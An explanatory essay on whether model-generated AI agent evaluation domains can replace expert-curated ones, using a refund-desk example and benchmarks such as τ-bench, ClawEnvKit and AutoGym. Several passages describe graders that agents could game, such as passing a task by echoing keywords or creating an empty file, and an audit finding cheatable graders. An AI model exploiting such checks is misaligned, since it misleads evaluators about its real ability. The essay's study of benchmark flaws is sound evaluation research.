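# Generated and Hand-Curated Evaluation Domains for AI: Can Generation Replace Expert Curation?

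## What an evaluation domain is and how one is made

An evaluation domain is a test world for an AI system. It has a setting, rules, data, tools the system may use, tasks it has to do, and graders (code, scoring rubrics or judging models) that check whether it did them. People who know a field can build one by hand. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can also write one in minutes from a short description, but researchers disagree about whether this can replace building domains by hand.

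According to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, evaluators of earlier language models mostly used a prompt, a response and some logic to grade the response. An agent is a model that uses tools over many turns to look things up and change records, so its testers must also supply a world with information to look up and records to change. A benchmark is a published set of tasks and graders that lets different teams test their models in the same way, and it may contain several domains.

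### A refund desk

Take an invented shop that sells household goods and wants to test an agent for its refund desk. The domain starts with a policy, which the agent can read:

1. A customer may return an item within 30 days of delivery.
2. If the customer has opened the box, the shop keeps 10% of the price.
3. Items from a final sale get no refund.
4. Refunds go to the original payment method.
5. The agent states the amount and waits for the customer's yes before it refunds anything.

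The next part is a database that records each order's customer, items, prices, delivery date, payment method and past refunds. The agent can reach it only through three tools: one looks up an order, one issues a refund, and one passes the customer to a human colleague.

In an example task, a customer called Dana asks on 20 March for a refund on a kettle and a lamp that arrived on 1 March. The kettle cost $40, and she has opened the box. The lamp cost $25 in a final sale. A second language model plays Dana, following instructions that the agent never sees. These specify what she wants, what she knows, and what she will answer if the agent asks about the box. A scenario is a task together with the situation around it, such as Dana being furious or a manager having told the agent to keep refunds down.

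When the conversation ends, the grader compares the database with the expected state, in which the only change is a $36 refund to Dana's card for the kettle. If the two match, the agent passes.

This is a small version of the design that Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) used in *τ-bench* for two customer-service domains, a shop and an airline. Their grader also checks that the agent told the customer certain facts, such as an amount. It ignores the steps the agent took, as does *AutoForge* (2025), a system for generating such environments, because several different sequences of tool calls can solve one task correctly. But this means that an agent that refunds $36 without waiting for Dana's yes passes despite breaking the policy. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a pass may be necessary for a good conversation without being sufficient. And if Dana had asked only about the lamp, the correct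 final database would be unchanged, so an agent could reach that state by doing nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found this flaw in τ-bench, as they report in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*.

### Where someone has to know the trade

A programmer who has never worked in a shop could write the three tools and fill the database. The policy is harder to write, because the five rules have gaps that are easy to miss. They don't settle whether the shop should still keep 10% if the kettle arrived cracked and Dana had to open the box to find out, whether a broken lamp from a final sale should really get no refund, or where the money should go if her bank has closed the card. Anyone who has worked at a refund desk for a week has seen these cases. An outsider discovers them only when a task happens to involve one, and then someone has to decide the right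 answer, because the grader will enforce it.

Such gaps occur in real benchmarks. The maintainers of τ-bench later revised its airline tasks, and *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) identifies two tasks that fall under the same clause of the airline's policy. The revision left the clause unchanged but gave the tasks opposite expected answers, so the agent should allow a workaround in one and refuse it in the other. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the policy that served the customer better than the expected answer did.

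Writing the tasks also takes knowledge of the trade. The writer has to know what customers ask for and make Dana's instructions specific enough that only one final state of the database is correct. If the instructions don't give her preferred payment method, the simulated Dana may choose different ones in different runs. To remove such ambiguities, Yao and colleagues wrote an instruction, ran an agent on it, read the conversation, fixed anything that was unclear and repeated the process. They ran each shop task more than 40 times and checked every task that the agent rarely or never solved. They describe the work as difficult and say it requires a deep understanding of both the domain and what agents can do.

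They also chose easy domains on purpose. They started with shops and airlines partly because common sense is enough to write plausible data and rules for them, and they left medicine, tax and law for later. A method that works for retail may therefore fail for tax. Policies have also grown larger, and *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes a banking domain where the agent has to find the relevant rules among roughly 700 interlinked documents.

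### From hand-written to fully generated

At one end of the range, people write everything. The shop's staff write the policy, the orders, and the case of Dana and her $36. Next along the range, a model writes a draft and people correct it. The model produces a refund policy in a minute, then someone who knows the refund desk removes the rule no shop would have and adds the case of the cracked kettle.

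In grounded generation, the model works from documents, such as the shop's actual refund manual and old complaints. The pipeline in *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) starts from a workspace of real files. A model writes an instruction for the agent and a hidden plan for solving the task, and the pipeline checks the plan's main factual claims against the files before turning them into grading criteria. The documents are meant to supply information the model lacks. *DataPrep-Bench* (2026), which concerns training data, describes data generated without outside sources as anchored in the generator's own prior, which here means roughly the model's existing picture of refund desks.

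Expansion starts from a seed, which is an example or short description that a person wrote. For example, someone writes Dana's task and the generator makes 500 variations of it. In the simplest version, the seed is a template with blanks for names and numbers. The mathematics test GSM-Symbolic works this way, according to the survey of automated methods in *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (2026). In more ambitious versions, a model reads the seeds and invents similar cases.

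At the most automated end, a person supplies little more than a short description, such as "a refund desk for a household-goods shop", and a model writes the rest. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) describes a system in which a model takes a plain-language specification and writes the task, chooses the tools, fills in the data and sets the scoring. Another model call checks for impossible tasks, such as a request to fetch tomorrow's emails. The system produced 1,040 environments for $80 in model fees, or about eight cents each.

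Most benchmarks draw their items from more than one source. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from major conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found that only about a third relied on a single source. Of the 445, 43.3% used new items that their authors wrote by hand, 42.6% reused items from older benchmarks and 31.2% used items generated by language models, with some benchmarks counted in more than one group. The share with model-written items has probably risen since 2024.

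### How τ²-bench came about

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to τ-bench, added a domain for telephone support. The simulated customer's phone has stopped working, and the customer has their own tools, such as switching off airplane mode or reseating the SIM card, so the agent has to talk them through the repair.

The team first prompted a model to write a requirements document covering the business logic, the database layout and the functions. A model then used that document to write the code, a mock database and unit tests, which are small programs that each check one piece of the code. People refined the code until all the tests passed. The team repeated the procedure for the customer's phone.

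A program assembled the tasks from small faults, each with a function that causes it, one that repairs it and one that checks the repair. For example, the program turns airplane mode on and unseats the SIM card. The customer has to undo both, and the check is whether the phone has service again. The team wrote 15 groups of faults. Taking at most one fault from each group gave 2,285 combinations, and the team kept 114, balanced by type of complaint and number of faults. For every task, the program confirms that the repairs work and that the problem persists until the last repair is done.

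A model wrote the policy from the finished tasks and their solutions. People then reviewed the tools, policy and faults together.

That order has an advantage, since a policy written from the tasks is unlikely to contradict them the way the airline policy did. But neither the order nor the unit tests ensure that a phone company would run its support desk this way. A model wrote the tests from the same requirements document as the code, so passing them shows only that the code fits the document. A person who knows phone support has to judge whether the document is realistic.

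*AutoGym* (2026), which presents a generator of such environments, still classes τ²-bench as manually authored, which is fair by the usual standards. "Hand-curated" usually means that people who know the field chose, wrote or corrected the content item by item, whether or not a model helped write it. Even for the original τ-bench, GPT-4 wrote the code that filled the databases. Barres and colleagues say that extending τ²-bench to new domains "still heavily relies on human experts", and they call for research into automating it.

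### What makes a domain good

A task has item validity if it follows its specification, can be solved and has a correct grader. If Dana's grader expects $40, the task is broken, however good the rest of the domain is. Under Anthropic's proposed test, two experts working separately should agree on whether an agent passed. Anthropic also advises writing a reference solution for every task to prove that the task can be solved and that the grader accepts a correct answer. Code that runs is weaker evidence of validity. In *BenchMeUp*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2026) had agents build software-engineering benchmarks from written specifications, and they report that the benchmarks run but that "validity beyond execution still needs to be checked".

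A test has construct validity if its scores measure the ability it claims to measure. It can lack construct validity even when every item is sound. When Yao and colleagues took the policy away from the agent, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8% in the airline domain, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% in the shop domain. The shop tasks were therefore a poor measure of whether that model follows written rules, because it could guess most of them. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out a broader, statistical check: scores should correlate more strongly with scores on other tests of the same ability than with scores on tests of different abilities. Only 53.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity.

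Difficulty is the share of tasks that current models fail. When the banking domain came out, the best model, GPT-5.2, solved about 25% of the tasks, and only 40% when it received exactly the documents it needed. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reported these results in its announcement, *𝜏³-Bench*. Discrimination is whether scores separate better models from worse ones, and a domain can be hard without it. If half the tasks are trivial and the other half are broken, every model scores 50%. Discrimination also disappears once the best models solve nearly every task, which researchers call saturation.

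Coverage is how much of the field the tasks reach. A test of a refund desk with five hundred requests about opened kettles and none about cracked ones would have poor coverage. In *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*, Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measure coverage by having experts list the kinds of case that matter, then counting how many kinds have enough examples. This method finds gaps only among the kinds the experts listed. They also split realism, the resemblance to situations the system would meet in use, into content and style. A customer who wants a refund on a kettle is realistic in content, but probably not in style if she opens with her order number and three well-formed paragraphs.

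The last quality is freedom from contamination, which means that the test material does not appear in a model's training data. A model trained on Dana's task may reproduce the $36 without working it out. Bean and colleagues warn that reusing old datasets raises this risk.

These qualities conflict. Real customers are vague, so instructions tight enough to guarantee a single right outcome make Dana less lifelike. Yao and colleagues gave up some realism for consistency by choosing the simplest databases and policies they could.

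People disagree about which of these qualities a generator can deliver without an expert. *AutoGym* argues that hand-made domains set the standard for realism, but their range of tasks is fixed once they are built, they become too easy as models improve, and extending them is expensive. *ELAIPBench* (2025), a test of how well models understand research papers, argues that generated questions are limited by the generator's own "comprehension ceiling" and often lack depth. Few people object to a model writing the tool that looks up Dana's order. The dispute is about who should write the refund policy, think of the cracked kettle, and decide that the right answer is $36.

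## The case for replacing hand curation with generation

Suppose the shop from the refund-desk example cuts its return window from 30 days to 14. Dana asked for a refund 19 days after her kettle arrived, so she now gets nothing instead of $36, and every other task that falls between the two limits needs a new answer too. People would have to go through hand-written tasks again to correct them, but they could update model-generated tasks by changing one line of the description and rerunning the generator.

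People who build generators have several such complaints about hand-made tests. *ClawEnvKit* estimates that one benchmark takes hundreds of hours of labour, after which the tasks are fixed and open to contamination. *AutoGym* adds that nobody can adapt a finished set of tasks to target a particular model's weaknesses. A generator seems to solve all these problems, because it can write tasks for a few cents each, write new ones on the day of the test, cover trades that no benchmark team has had time for, and produce more of the tasks a model gets wrong. If the generated tasks are about as good as the ones experts write, there is little reason to keep paying experts.

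*ClawEnvKit* provides the most direct evidence on whether they are that good, since it compares a generated benchmark with a hand-made one of the same size.

### How ClawEnvKit builds an environment

The system makes tasks for agents like OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that works through a person's email, calendar, files and other services. It treats every environment as a triple, E = (P, M, C):

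- P is the request in ordinary language, such as Dana asking for her refund.
- M is what the agent has to work with: the tools, plus a log in which the server records every call and its outcome.
- C is a list of checks, each with a weight. The weights add up to 1.

Each check scores what the agent did from 0 to 1. The basic score is the weighted sum, R = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ. For Dana's kettle, C might give a weight of 20% to looking up the order, 50% to refunding $36, and 30% to a clear explanation, as judged by another model. An agent that looks up the order, refunds $40 by mistake, and gets 0.7 from the judge would score 0.2 + 0 + 0.21 = 0.41.

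That sum is the agent's completion, and the final score combines it with two other measures:

score = safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × robustness)

Safety is 0 if the agent did something forbidden and 1 otherwise. The imitation services deliberately return an error or a delay on a quarter of calls, and robustness is the share of these faults from which the agent recovered. If Dana's agent broke no safety rule and recovered from every fault, its final score would be 0.8 × 0.41 + 0.2, or about 0.53.

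*ClawEnvKit* argues that this format makes generation feasible. For a grader like τ-bench's, the task writer has to work out every change a correct run would make to the database. A list of checks only requires the writer to name the tools the agent should call and describe what a good reply contains. However, it is somewhat less precise. A safety check can forbid a tool outright or forbid certain words in the output, but it can't forbid a refund on the lamp while allowing one on the kettle, because both use the same tool.

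A new environment is generated in three stages. The first is the parser, a single call to a model that picks the services a task needs and lists the actions, objects and constraints it must contain. For example, if the request is for a task about scheduling a meeting and emailing everyone about it, the parser picks a calendar and a mailbox. Creating an event is an action, the attendees are an object, and "don't delete existing events" is a constraint.

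The generator then writes P, M and C and fills the services with records. To avoid repeated tasks, the system prompts the generator for a different tool action each time and gives it the names of the last ten tasks. If a task needs a service that the library lacks, the generator designs a small imitation, tests it and asks the user to confirm it.

The validator decides whether to keep the result. It runs twelve structural checks, including whether the task has at least three scoring checks and one safety check, and whether the safety rules forbid an action that the scoring requires. It also confirms that everything on the parser's list appears in the finished task, and it uses a model to check whether the task is possible. If a task fails, the generator retries up to three times before the system drops it.

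Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the 1,040 environments of the Auto-ClawEval benchmark in this way. The comparison with human work uses a smaller version, Auto-ClawEval-Mini, which has 104 tasks.

### The comparison with Claw-Eval

The human side of the comparison is *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests the same kind of agent. Human annotators curated and verified its tasks and rubrics. It had 104 tasks when the ClawEnvKit team copied it.

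A model rated both benchmarks. On a scale from 0 to 1 for coherence (how well the request, tools and checks fit together), the generated tasks averaged 0.59 and the hand-made ones 0.51. On a scale from 1 to 5 for clarity, they averaged about 3.5 and 3.38, respectively. Both benchmarks scored 100% on validity. *ClawEnvKit* concludes that generated environments match or exceed human-curated ones.

The coherence result is weak evidence for that. To rate coherence, the judge has to see whether the checks measure what was requested. In the generated tasks the checks are a readable list, but in Claw-Eval they are inside grading code that the judge could not inspect directly. *ClawEnvKit* explains the gap this way, and also says that mismatches between request and checks are specific to generated tasks and that human authors naturally avoid them. If so, the human-written tasks probably scored lower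 because their checks were harder to see. No person rated the tasks in either benchmark, and the generated tasks' score of 0.59 out of 1 isn't high.

The clarity gap is about 0.15 points on a five-point scale. Clearer requests aren't always better, and AutoGym makes its requests vaguer on purpose.

Validity here means that the system can execute every check and that the weights add up. The validator discards any task that fails, so the generated set necessarily scores 100%. A sample task in *ClawEnvKit* shows that a valid task can still have serious flaws. It asks the agent to restore a crashed database from its WAL journal, a file of recent changes. The environment contains only a text file with instructions and details about the database, so there seems to be no database to restore. The grader gives 35% for using the words "WAL", "journal" and "recovery", 10% for "checkpoint" and "integrity",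 5% if a file with the right name exists, and 50% based on a model's judgment of the work.

Four of those five words are in the request. An agent that repeated the request and created an empty file would get 35% + 5% + 5% = 45% of completion, even if the judge gave it zero. The task uses no services, so the agent would meet no faults and its robustness would default to 1. Its final score would be 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 = 0.56. When ClawEnvKit combines repeated runs, it counts a task as solved at 0.5 or above by default.

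ClawEnvKit did check for the opposite error, graders that are too strict, by reading all 52 runs in which an agent made at least ten tool calls and still scored below 0.4. In none of them had the grader rejected a correct solution, and in 43 the agent had used a wrong parameter name. This is decent evidence that the graders are rarely too strict with agents that make many tool calls, but it can't reveal graders that are too lenient, like the one for the database task.

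The comparison also starts from human work. For each of Claw-Eval's 104 tasks, the system identified which services the task used and wrote a new task for the same services. The 24 categories and the initial library of 15 imitation services also came from Claw-Eval. People had already decided what an office assistant should be able to do and built most of the environment it would work in. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can write more tasks for an environment that people designed, which is useful but falls short of replacing the designers.

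Quality ratings also don't show whether the two benchmarks would rank models alike, and there is some reason to doubt that they would. On Auto-ClawEval, the cheap GPT-5-nano scored 54.9 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.4, but Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent solver on a later version of Claw-Eval.

*ClawEnvKit* also claims that scores on the full and small versions of its generated benchmark differ by less than 2% for all models and harnesses (a harness is the software that connects a model to its tools), and presents this as proof that generation can enlarge a benchmark without loss of quality. Its own results contradict the 2% figure. MiniMax M2.7 scores 49.4 on the full version and 44.9 on the small one, while MiniMax M2.5 scores 43.6 and 51.4, which reverses their order. Scores for GPT-5.4 and the harnesses NanoClaw, ZeroClaw and PicoClaw also differ by more than 2 points between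 the versions.

The MiniMax numbers may reflect a clerical error. If someone swapped the two models' results on the small version, the real gaps would be 2.0 and 1.3 points, and the completion figures would also match well. The other four gaps would remain. A test with 104 tasks is noisy, so gaps of this size are not alarming, but they mean the small version isn't the reliable substitute the paper presents it as.

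### How much cheaper?

*ClawEnvKit* reports that generation costs 13,800 times less than human curation. Its 1,040 generated environments cost $80, or 7.7 cents each. The paper assumes that human curation takes about two hours per task but gives no wage. The reported ratio implies a human cost of about $1,060 per task, or roughly $530 an hour. *AutoGym* similarly prices a task made by an expert at $500 to $1,000 for 1 to 1.5 hours of work, and its own tasks at $2 to $5.

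These wages would be unusually high for annotators, but even at $50 an hour, a hand-made task would cost $100, about 1,300 times as much as a generated one.

The saving depends far more on whether anyone checks the output. If a person paid the same $50 an hour spends 15 minutes checking that each generated task makes sense and that its grader is right, that adds $12.50 per task, or $13,000 for all of Auto-ClawEval. The saving then drops from 1,300-fold to about eightfold, which is still large. The 1,300-fold figure includes no human review, and a reviewer would probably have noticed that the database task was missing its database.

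The cost estimate in *AutoGym* has the same gap. Human inspectors validated every task kept in its main experiment, confirming that the agent could reach the answer and that the grader's criteria fitted the task. *AutoGym* treats this work as a one-time study and excludes it from the $2 to $5 estimate, while the $500 to $1,000 estimate for experts includes quality assurance.

Past a certain point, making tasks cheaper to write also stops mattering much, because running them costs money too. *ClawEnvKit* estimates that one pass through the 1,040 tasks with Claude Opus costs $100 to $300, so a single evaluation can cost more than writing the whole benchmark did.

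### Aiming at a model's weak points

A generator that could find where a model fails and write more tasks there would be worth having even if it cost more than hand curation. AutoGym attempts this. It builds "gyms", each with a task, an environment and a verifier (a grader). The gyms are mainly for training agents, but AutoGym's experiments use them as tests.

AutoGym starts with a blueprint that fixes the solution, the data the agent will need and the grading criteria, whereas many generators write the question first and look for the right answer afterwards. AutoGym then builds the environment around the blueprint and computes the answer by running the solution on the finished data. In one example, a purchasing manager asks whether his suppliers in the Asia-Pacific region are "hitting the mark" this quarter, without defining the phrase. The agent has to find the delivery log, pick out the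 96 relevant deliveries from 800 rows, work out that 78 of them (81.25%) arrived on time, and compare that rate with the 90% target in a table of policies. AutoGym adds traps, such as an 85% target that applies to a different measure, and a log that shows only 50 rows at a time.

A person can adjust the number of steps, the vagueness of the request and the number of traps. To test the effect of these settings, AutoGym gave two models eight attempts at each task in several sets. It classed a task as hard if the average score was below 0.30 and as easy if it was 0.80 or higher. The first four sets in the table use the same seven office tools. Agent World Model is an earlier generator.

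| Set of tasks | Hard for Claude Opus 4.6 | Easy for Claude Opus 4.6 | Hard for gpt-oss-120b | Easy for gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by experts (300 tasks) | 21.5% | 66.1% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Agent World Model (217) | 4.0% | 90.0% | 9.0% | 78.0% |
| AutoGym, low settings (297) | 10.0% | 55.3% | 33.4% | 26.1% |
| AutoGym, high settings (280) | 39.0% | 51.0% | 70.0% | 13.0% |
| AutoGym, aimed at dates and times (92) | 6.5% | 89.2% | 20.7% | 58.7% |

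The settings work. At the high settings, the share of tasks that were hard for Claude Opus 4.6 was nearly twice as large in AutoGym's set as in the experts' set.

But a task can also be hard because it is broken. AutoGym first generated 350 tasks at the high settings, and 57% of them were hard for Claude Opus 4.6. After three rounds of repair, 280 tasks remained and 39% were hard. The number of hard tasks fell from about 200 to 109, so nearly half of the apparent difficulty disappeared with the faults. *AutoGym* doesn't report a similar comparison for the experts' tasks, and some of their 21.5% may be broken too.

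The last row covers the experiment on aiming tasks at a model's weaknesses. AutoGym analyzes a model's failed attempts and sorts the results by ability. It makes tasks easier where the model succeeds less than 30% of the time and harder where it succeeds more than 80% of the time. gpt-oss-120b repeatedly had trouble with relative dates, time zones and repeating schedules, so the system wrote tasks about those. About 41% of these tasks were hard or medium for gpt-oss-120b, while 89% were easy for Claude Opus 4.6. *AutoGym* interprets this as a sign that the tasks targeted gpt-oss-120b's specific weaknesses.

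The same table makes that doubtful. The share of easy tasks differs between the two models by about 30 points in the aimed set, compared with 29 points in the unaimed set at low settings and 38 at high settings. Tasks aimed at a weakness of gpt-oss-120b separated it from the stronger model no better than unaimed tasks did, and more of them were easy for gpt-oss-120b. The aimed environments were simpler, which may explain some of this. A fair test would compare aimed and unaimed tasks of equal complexity, but the paper doesn't report one.

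The idea remains plausible, since a generator that can write one task about time zones can write fifty. The team also generated 600 tasks aimed at failures to follow instructions and trained a small model on them. The model's reward rose over 500 training steps, but this was on the generated tasks, and there was no score on a separate test.

### Breadth and freshness

The clearest advantage of generation is breadth. τ²-bench has three domains, and each took a team considerable effort. *OmniaBench* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) covers 354 narrow application domains, grouped into 90 broader ones. The list was compiled from app stores, product documents and industry classifications, and it includes consumer apps, business software and the everyday work of employees. For each narrow domain, a web agent collected information about real products and workflows, and people refined the results.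 Qwen3.5, a model from Alibaba, then wrote the environments and tasks.

No team is likely to build OmniaBench's 354 domains by hand. But the benchmark is only partly generated, because human annotators later corrected the environments, tasks and graders for solvability and ambiguity. It supports the view that models make it practical to cover many domains when people refine the material before and after generation.

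OmniaBench also has few tasks in each domain, with 1,431 in the full set, or about four for each of its 354 narrow domains. If the refund desk were one of these domains, its four tasks might cover an opened kettle, a final-sale lamp, a late return and a lost parcel, but not the cracked kettle. Four tasks are also too few to measure well how good a model is in that domain, since a model that solves half of all such tasks will solve all or none of four about one time in eight. OmniaBench can show how a model does across many kinds of work, but a shop deciding whether to trust an agent with its refunds would need many more tasks like its own. A generator could write those too. *ClawEnvKit* proposes this as "live evaluation", in which a user describes a piece of work and gets a test for it on demand.

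Generation can supply fresh tasks, and a model can't have memorised a task written after its training ended. *ClawEnvKit* calls its environments "contamination-free by construction". Once the tasks are public, though, they can leak like any others. *OmniaBench* includes a harder subset of 644 tasks partly because the full set may become contaminated after release. A benchmark that is generated once and published therefore has the same problem as a hand-made one, and keeping the protection requires generating new tasks.

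When tasks are regenerated, scores on the old and new versions aren't directly comparable. If last year's model got 50% on last year's tasks and this year's model gets 55% on new ones, the new tasks may just be easier. Running the old model on the new tasks as well solves this, and is practical as long as the old model is still available.

Some hand-made tests change more than the argument for generation assumes. Claw-Eval has grown from 104 tasks at the start of April 2026 to 300, with 2,159 scoring criteria, according to Ye and colleagues. That is much slower than a system that writes 1,040 tasks in 18 hours, but people checked every Claw-Eval task.

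### What a thousand tasks buy

Having more tasks makes a score more precise, up to a point. If a model solves a share p of all possible tasks of some kind, and a test draws n of them independently, the standard error of its score, which is the typical distance between the score and the true share, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that solves half the tasks, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points with 104 tasks and 1.6 points with 1,040. The larger test can therefore detect smaller differences between models, and at eight cents a task the added precision seems cheap.

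But the tasks aren't independent. A model that is bad at reading invoices will fail many of the finance tasks, so the hundredth finance task adds less information than the first. If tasks come in groups of m and the correlation within a group is ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). The table gives the result for Auto-ClawEval's 24 categories at ρ = 0.1, first with equal category sizes and then with the real sizes, which range from 10 to 140 tasks.

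| Number of tasks | Independent tasks | 24 equal groups | Real category sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 | 4.9 points | 5.7 points | 6.3 points |
| 1,040 | 1.6 points | 3.5 points | 4.4 points |

With the real category sizes, 1,040 tasks give about as much information as 127 independent ones. The correlation of 0.1 is assumed, but it is probably not too high, because the OpenClaw harness's average score ranges from 15% to 98% depending on which combination of services a task uses. The true errors are somewhat smaller than calculated because the calculation treats tasks as pass or fail, while Auto-ClawEval gives partial credit. The calculation also treats the 24 categories as a sample of office work in general, so someone who cares only about those categories can use a smaller error. Comparing two models on the same tasks also cancels some of the noise.

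The best statistical argument for generation is that adding new kinds of work reduces the standard error much more than adding tasks in the same categories. With 24 equal groups and a correlation of 0.1 within groups, the standard error stays above 3.2 points even with a million tasks. On the same assumptions, the 644 tasks in OmniaBench's harder subset, spread over 354 domains, have a standard error of about 2.0 points, compared with 3.5 points for a test with 1,040 tasks in 24 groups.

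Hand-made tests have the same weakness. *Reward Engine* (2026), which describes a method for improving agents, uses 104 Claw-Eval task versions, but they come from only 68 scenarios because 36 of the scenarios appear in two languages. If a model always did equally well in both languages, the standard error would be 6.4 points, instead of the 4.9 expected from 104 independent tasks.

Adding tasks reduces the random error that comes from which tasks happen to be in the test, but it doesn't reduce an error that the tasks share. Suppose the generator writes every task so that the shop keeps 10% whenever the box is open, even when the customer had to open it to find a cracked kettle. If one task in ten involves damaged goods, an agent that refunds those customers in full, as the shop would want, loses up to 10 points. The loss is the same with 104 tasks as with 100,000, but the longer test gives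 the wrong score with a smaller margin of error. A single model wrote all of Auto-ClawEval, so anything it gets wrong about a trade can recur in every task that involves that point.

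## The case that expert knowledge cannot be generated

People who doubt that a model can replace experts mostly accept that it can build a working database and write a tidy list of checks. They doubt that it knows enough about the trade to decide what to check. Their argument has four premises:

1. A good test needs knowledge of how people do the work, what goes wrong in it, and which mistakes matter.
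2. Some of that knowledge is unwritten, or so rare in text that a model barely picks it up.
3. A generator without this knowledge writes plausible, average cases.
4. Only people who have the knowledge can tell that it is missing.

If all four claims are true, a generated domain has a fault that more generation won't fix, and a team that left out the experts to save money has nobody who could spot it. Different authors defend different parts of the argument, and some parts are much stronger than others.

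### A dispute at the bank

Suppose Dana complained to her bank as well as to the shop, and the bank has opened a dispute over the $40 she paid for the kettle. If the bank decides in her favour, it reverses the payment, which is called a chargeback, and the shop loses the money. Stanford University tells its merchants that a chargeback differs from a refund mainly in who starts it.

The shop's policy doesn't mention disputes. Under its five rules Dana gets $36, so a generator that works from the policy alone will probably write $36 into the grader. An experienced clerk would hold off on the refund, because it wouldn't cancel the dispute. Refunds and disputes are processed separately, and PayPal's *Disputing Chargebacks* warns merchants that they can lose double the original amount. Intuit, the maker of QuickBooks, tells merchants not to issue a direct refund once a chargeback notice arrives.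 If the agent refunds $36 and the shop then loses the dispute, the shop will have lost $76 on a $40 kettle. The grader would pass that agent and fail one that handed Dana to a human colleague.

The clerk would also see that the database has no field for disputes, so no agent could find out about Dana's. Adding the field isn't enough, because the correct behaviour depends on who handles the shop's card payments. According to its *Can I refund a dispute or chargeback?*, Adyen blocks refunds once a chargeback arrives, so a realistic refund tool for a shop that uses Adyen would return an error. If the shop wins the dispute, it can refund a Visa payment at once but has to wait 45 days to refund a Mastercard payment.

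However, this example supports the argument less than it seems to, because everything the clerk knows here is on payment companies' public help pages. A current model has probably seen such pages in training, and it might well add an open dispute if the prompt asked what goes wrong with refunds. The example shows that a refund policy contains only part of what a refund desk needs. That is a reason to give the generator more documents and better questions, but it doesn't show that a generator can't produce the knowledge.

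### What Bercovich looks for in a task

*What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) makes the most detailed case that good tasks come from people who have done the work. Ivan Bercovich reviews submissions to Terminal-Bench, a benchmark that tests agents on command-line jobs such as setting file permissions or installing an operating system. He complains that most people write tasks the way they write prompts, even though a prompt should help the agent succeed and a task should test whether it can. He says the most common problem he sees is model-written instructions, which he recognises immediately because they are wordy, over-structured and seem designed to help the agent pass.

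He also distinguishes clerical from conceptual difficulty. A task has clerical difficulty if agents fail it over formatting. At the refund desk, an agent might write "$36" in a field that should contain only a number, such as "36.00". A task has conceptual difficulty if the agent has to work out an approach and recover when something breaks. The refund agent might have to work out, for example, that a refund is the wrong move while the bank is still deciding.

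In Bercovich's own favourite task, the agent has to install Windows XP on a simulated computer. The instructions are short, but the agent has to build an installation disc that supplies every setting the installer might need, because one missing setting brings up a window that interrupts the installation. The test then searches the disk for 12 Windows files and compares a screenshot with the real login screen. Bercovich wants tests to check outcomes like this, regardless of how the agent reached them, and he criticises tests that look for a particular software library nobody asked for.

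In *Good Benchmarks* (2026), Bercovich warns that when authors generate data from a hypothesis, the grader can contain an assumption that only they hold. He compares this to inventing a simple-looking cipher that nobody else can solve. In one of his examples, an author adds typos to a set of invoices and writes a solution that catches exactly those typos but would miss others that are just as likely in real life.

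This evidence is one reviewer's experience. Bercovich doesn't compare generated tasks with hand-written ones, and human authors also make most of the mistakes he lists. For example, an audit he cites found graders that agents can cheat in over 15% of the tasks in five public benchmarks. But he is persuasive on the first premise. Most of the early Terminal-Bench tasks were jobs that a contributor had done at work, so the author already knew some of what goes wrong.

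Other teams have reached the same view. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), professionals write tasks from their own jobs and supply authentic files, and a model only audits their drafts. *KWBench* (2026) tests whether models notice problems in office work without a hint. Each task starts from a record of the common errors and the point that a good answer must recognise. At least three models then draft grading criteria from this record, and the benchmark's author picks the best ones.

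Some evidence suggests that experts aren't good at producing such lists on demand. *Task-Aware LLM Routing with Multi-Level Task-Profile-Guided Data Synthesis for Cold-Start Scenarios* (2026), a study of how to send each question to the most suitable model, required a varied set of task types. It reports that three PhD-level researchers tried several times and failed to produce one, even for their own fields, while models did so easily. A clerk asked to name every kind of refund problem might also stop after ten. That is a reason to collect cases from records as well as from memory, but the knowledge for the test must still come from somewhere, so the first premise still holds.

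### How much is unwritten?

Most trades leave written records. A shop has a manual, complaints and chat logs, and anyone who reads a year of those logs will probably find a case of a cracked kettle, even if they have never worked at the desk.

Some expert knowledge is written down, but in obscure places. In the Shopify forum thread *I lost a chargeback, but can't cancel the order without refunding it*, a merchant who had lost $382.05 to a chargeback couldn't close the order without refunding the same money again. A clerk who has met this problem will remember it, but a generator is unlikely to include it unless someone supplies the thread.

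Other knowledge belongs to a single organisation. Truong and colleagues worked with school social workers in the United States who observe classrooms and ask a chatbot for questions to discuss with the teacher. Their training taught them to interpret a child's behaviour through the child's "brainstate". The researchers gave a model a two-sentence description of the field and three example prompts, and asked it to write 100 test prompts. None of them used this idea. The researchers then filled in a template describing who uses the chatbot, for what, and how the situations vary, and revised it with six social workers until everyone agreed. With the template, the model wrote prompts about brainstates. By the team's automatic measures, the results were about as good without any example prompts.

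This knowledge was missing from the prompt, but the workers could put it into words when asked. Their training presumably also included written materials.

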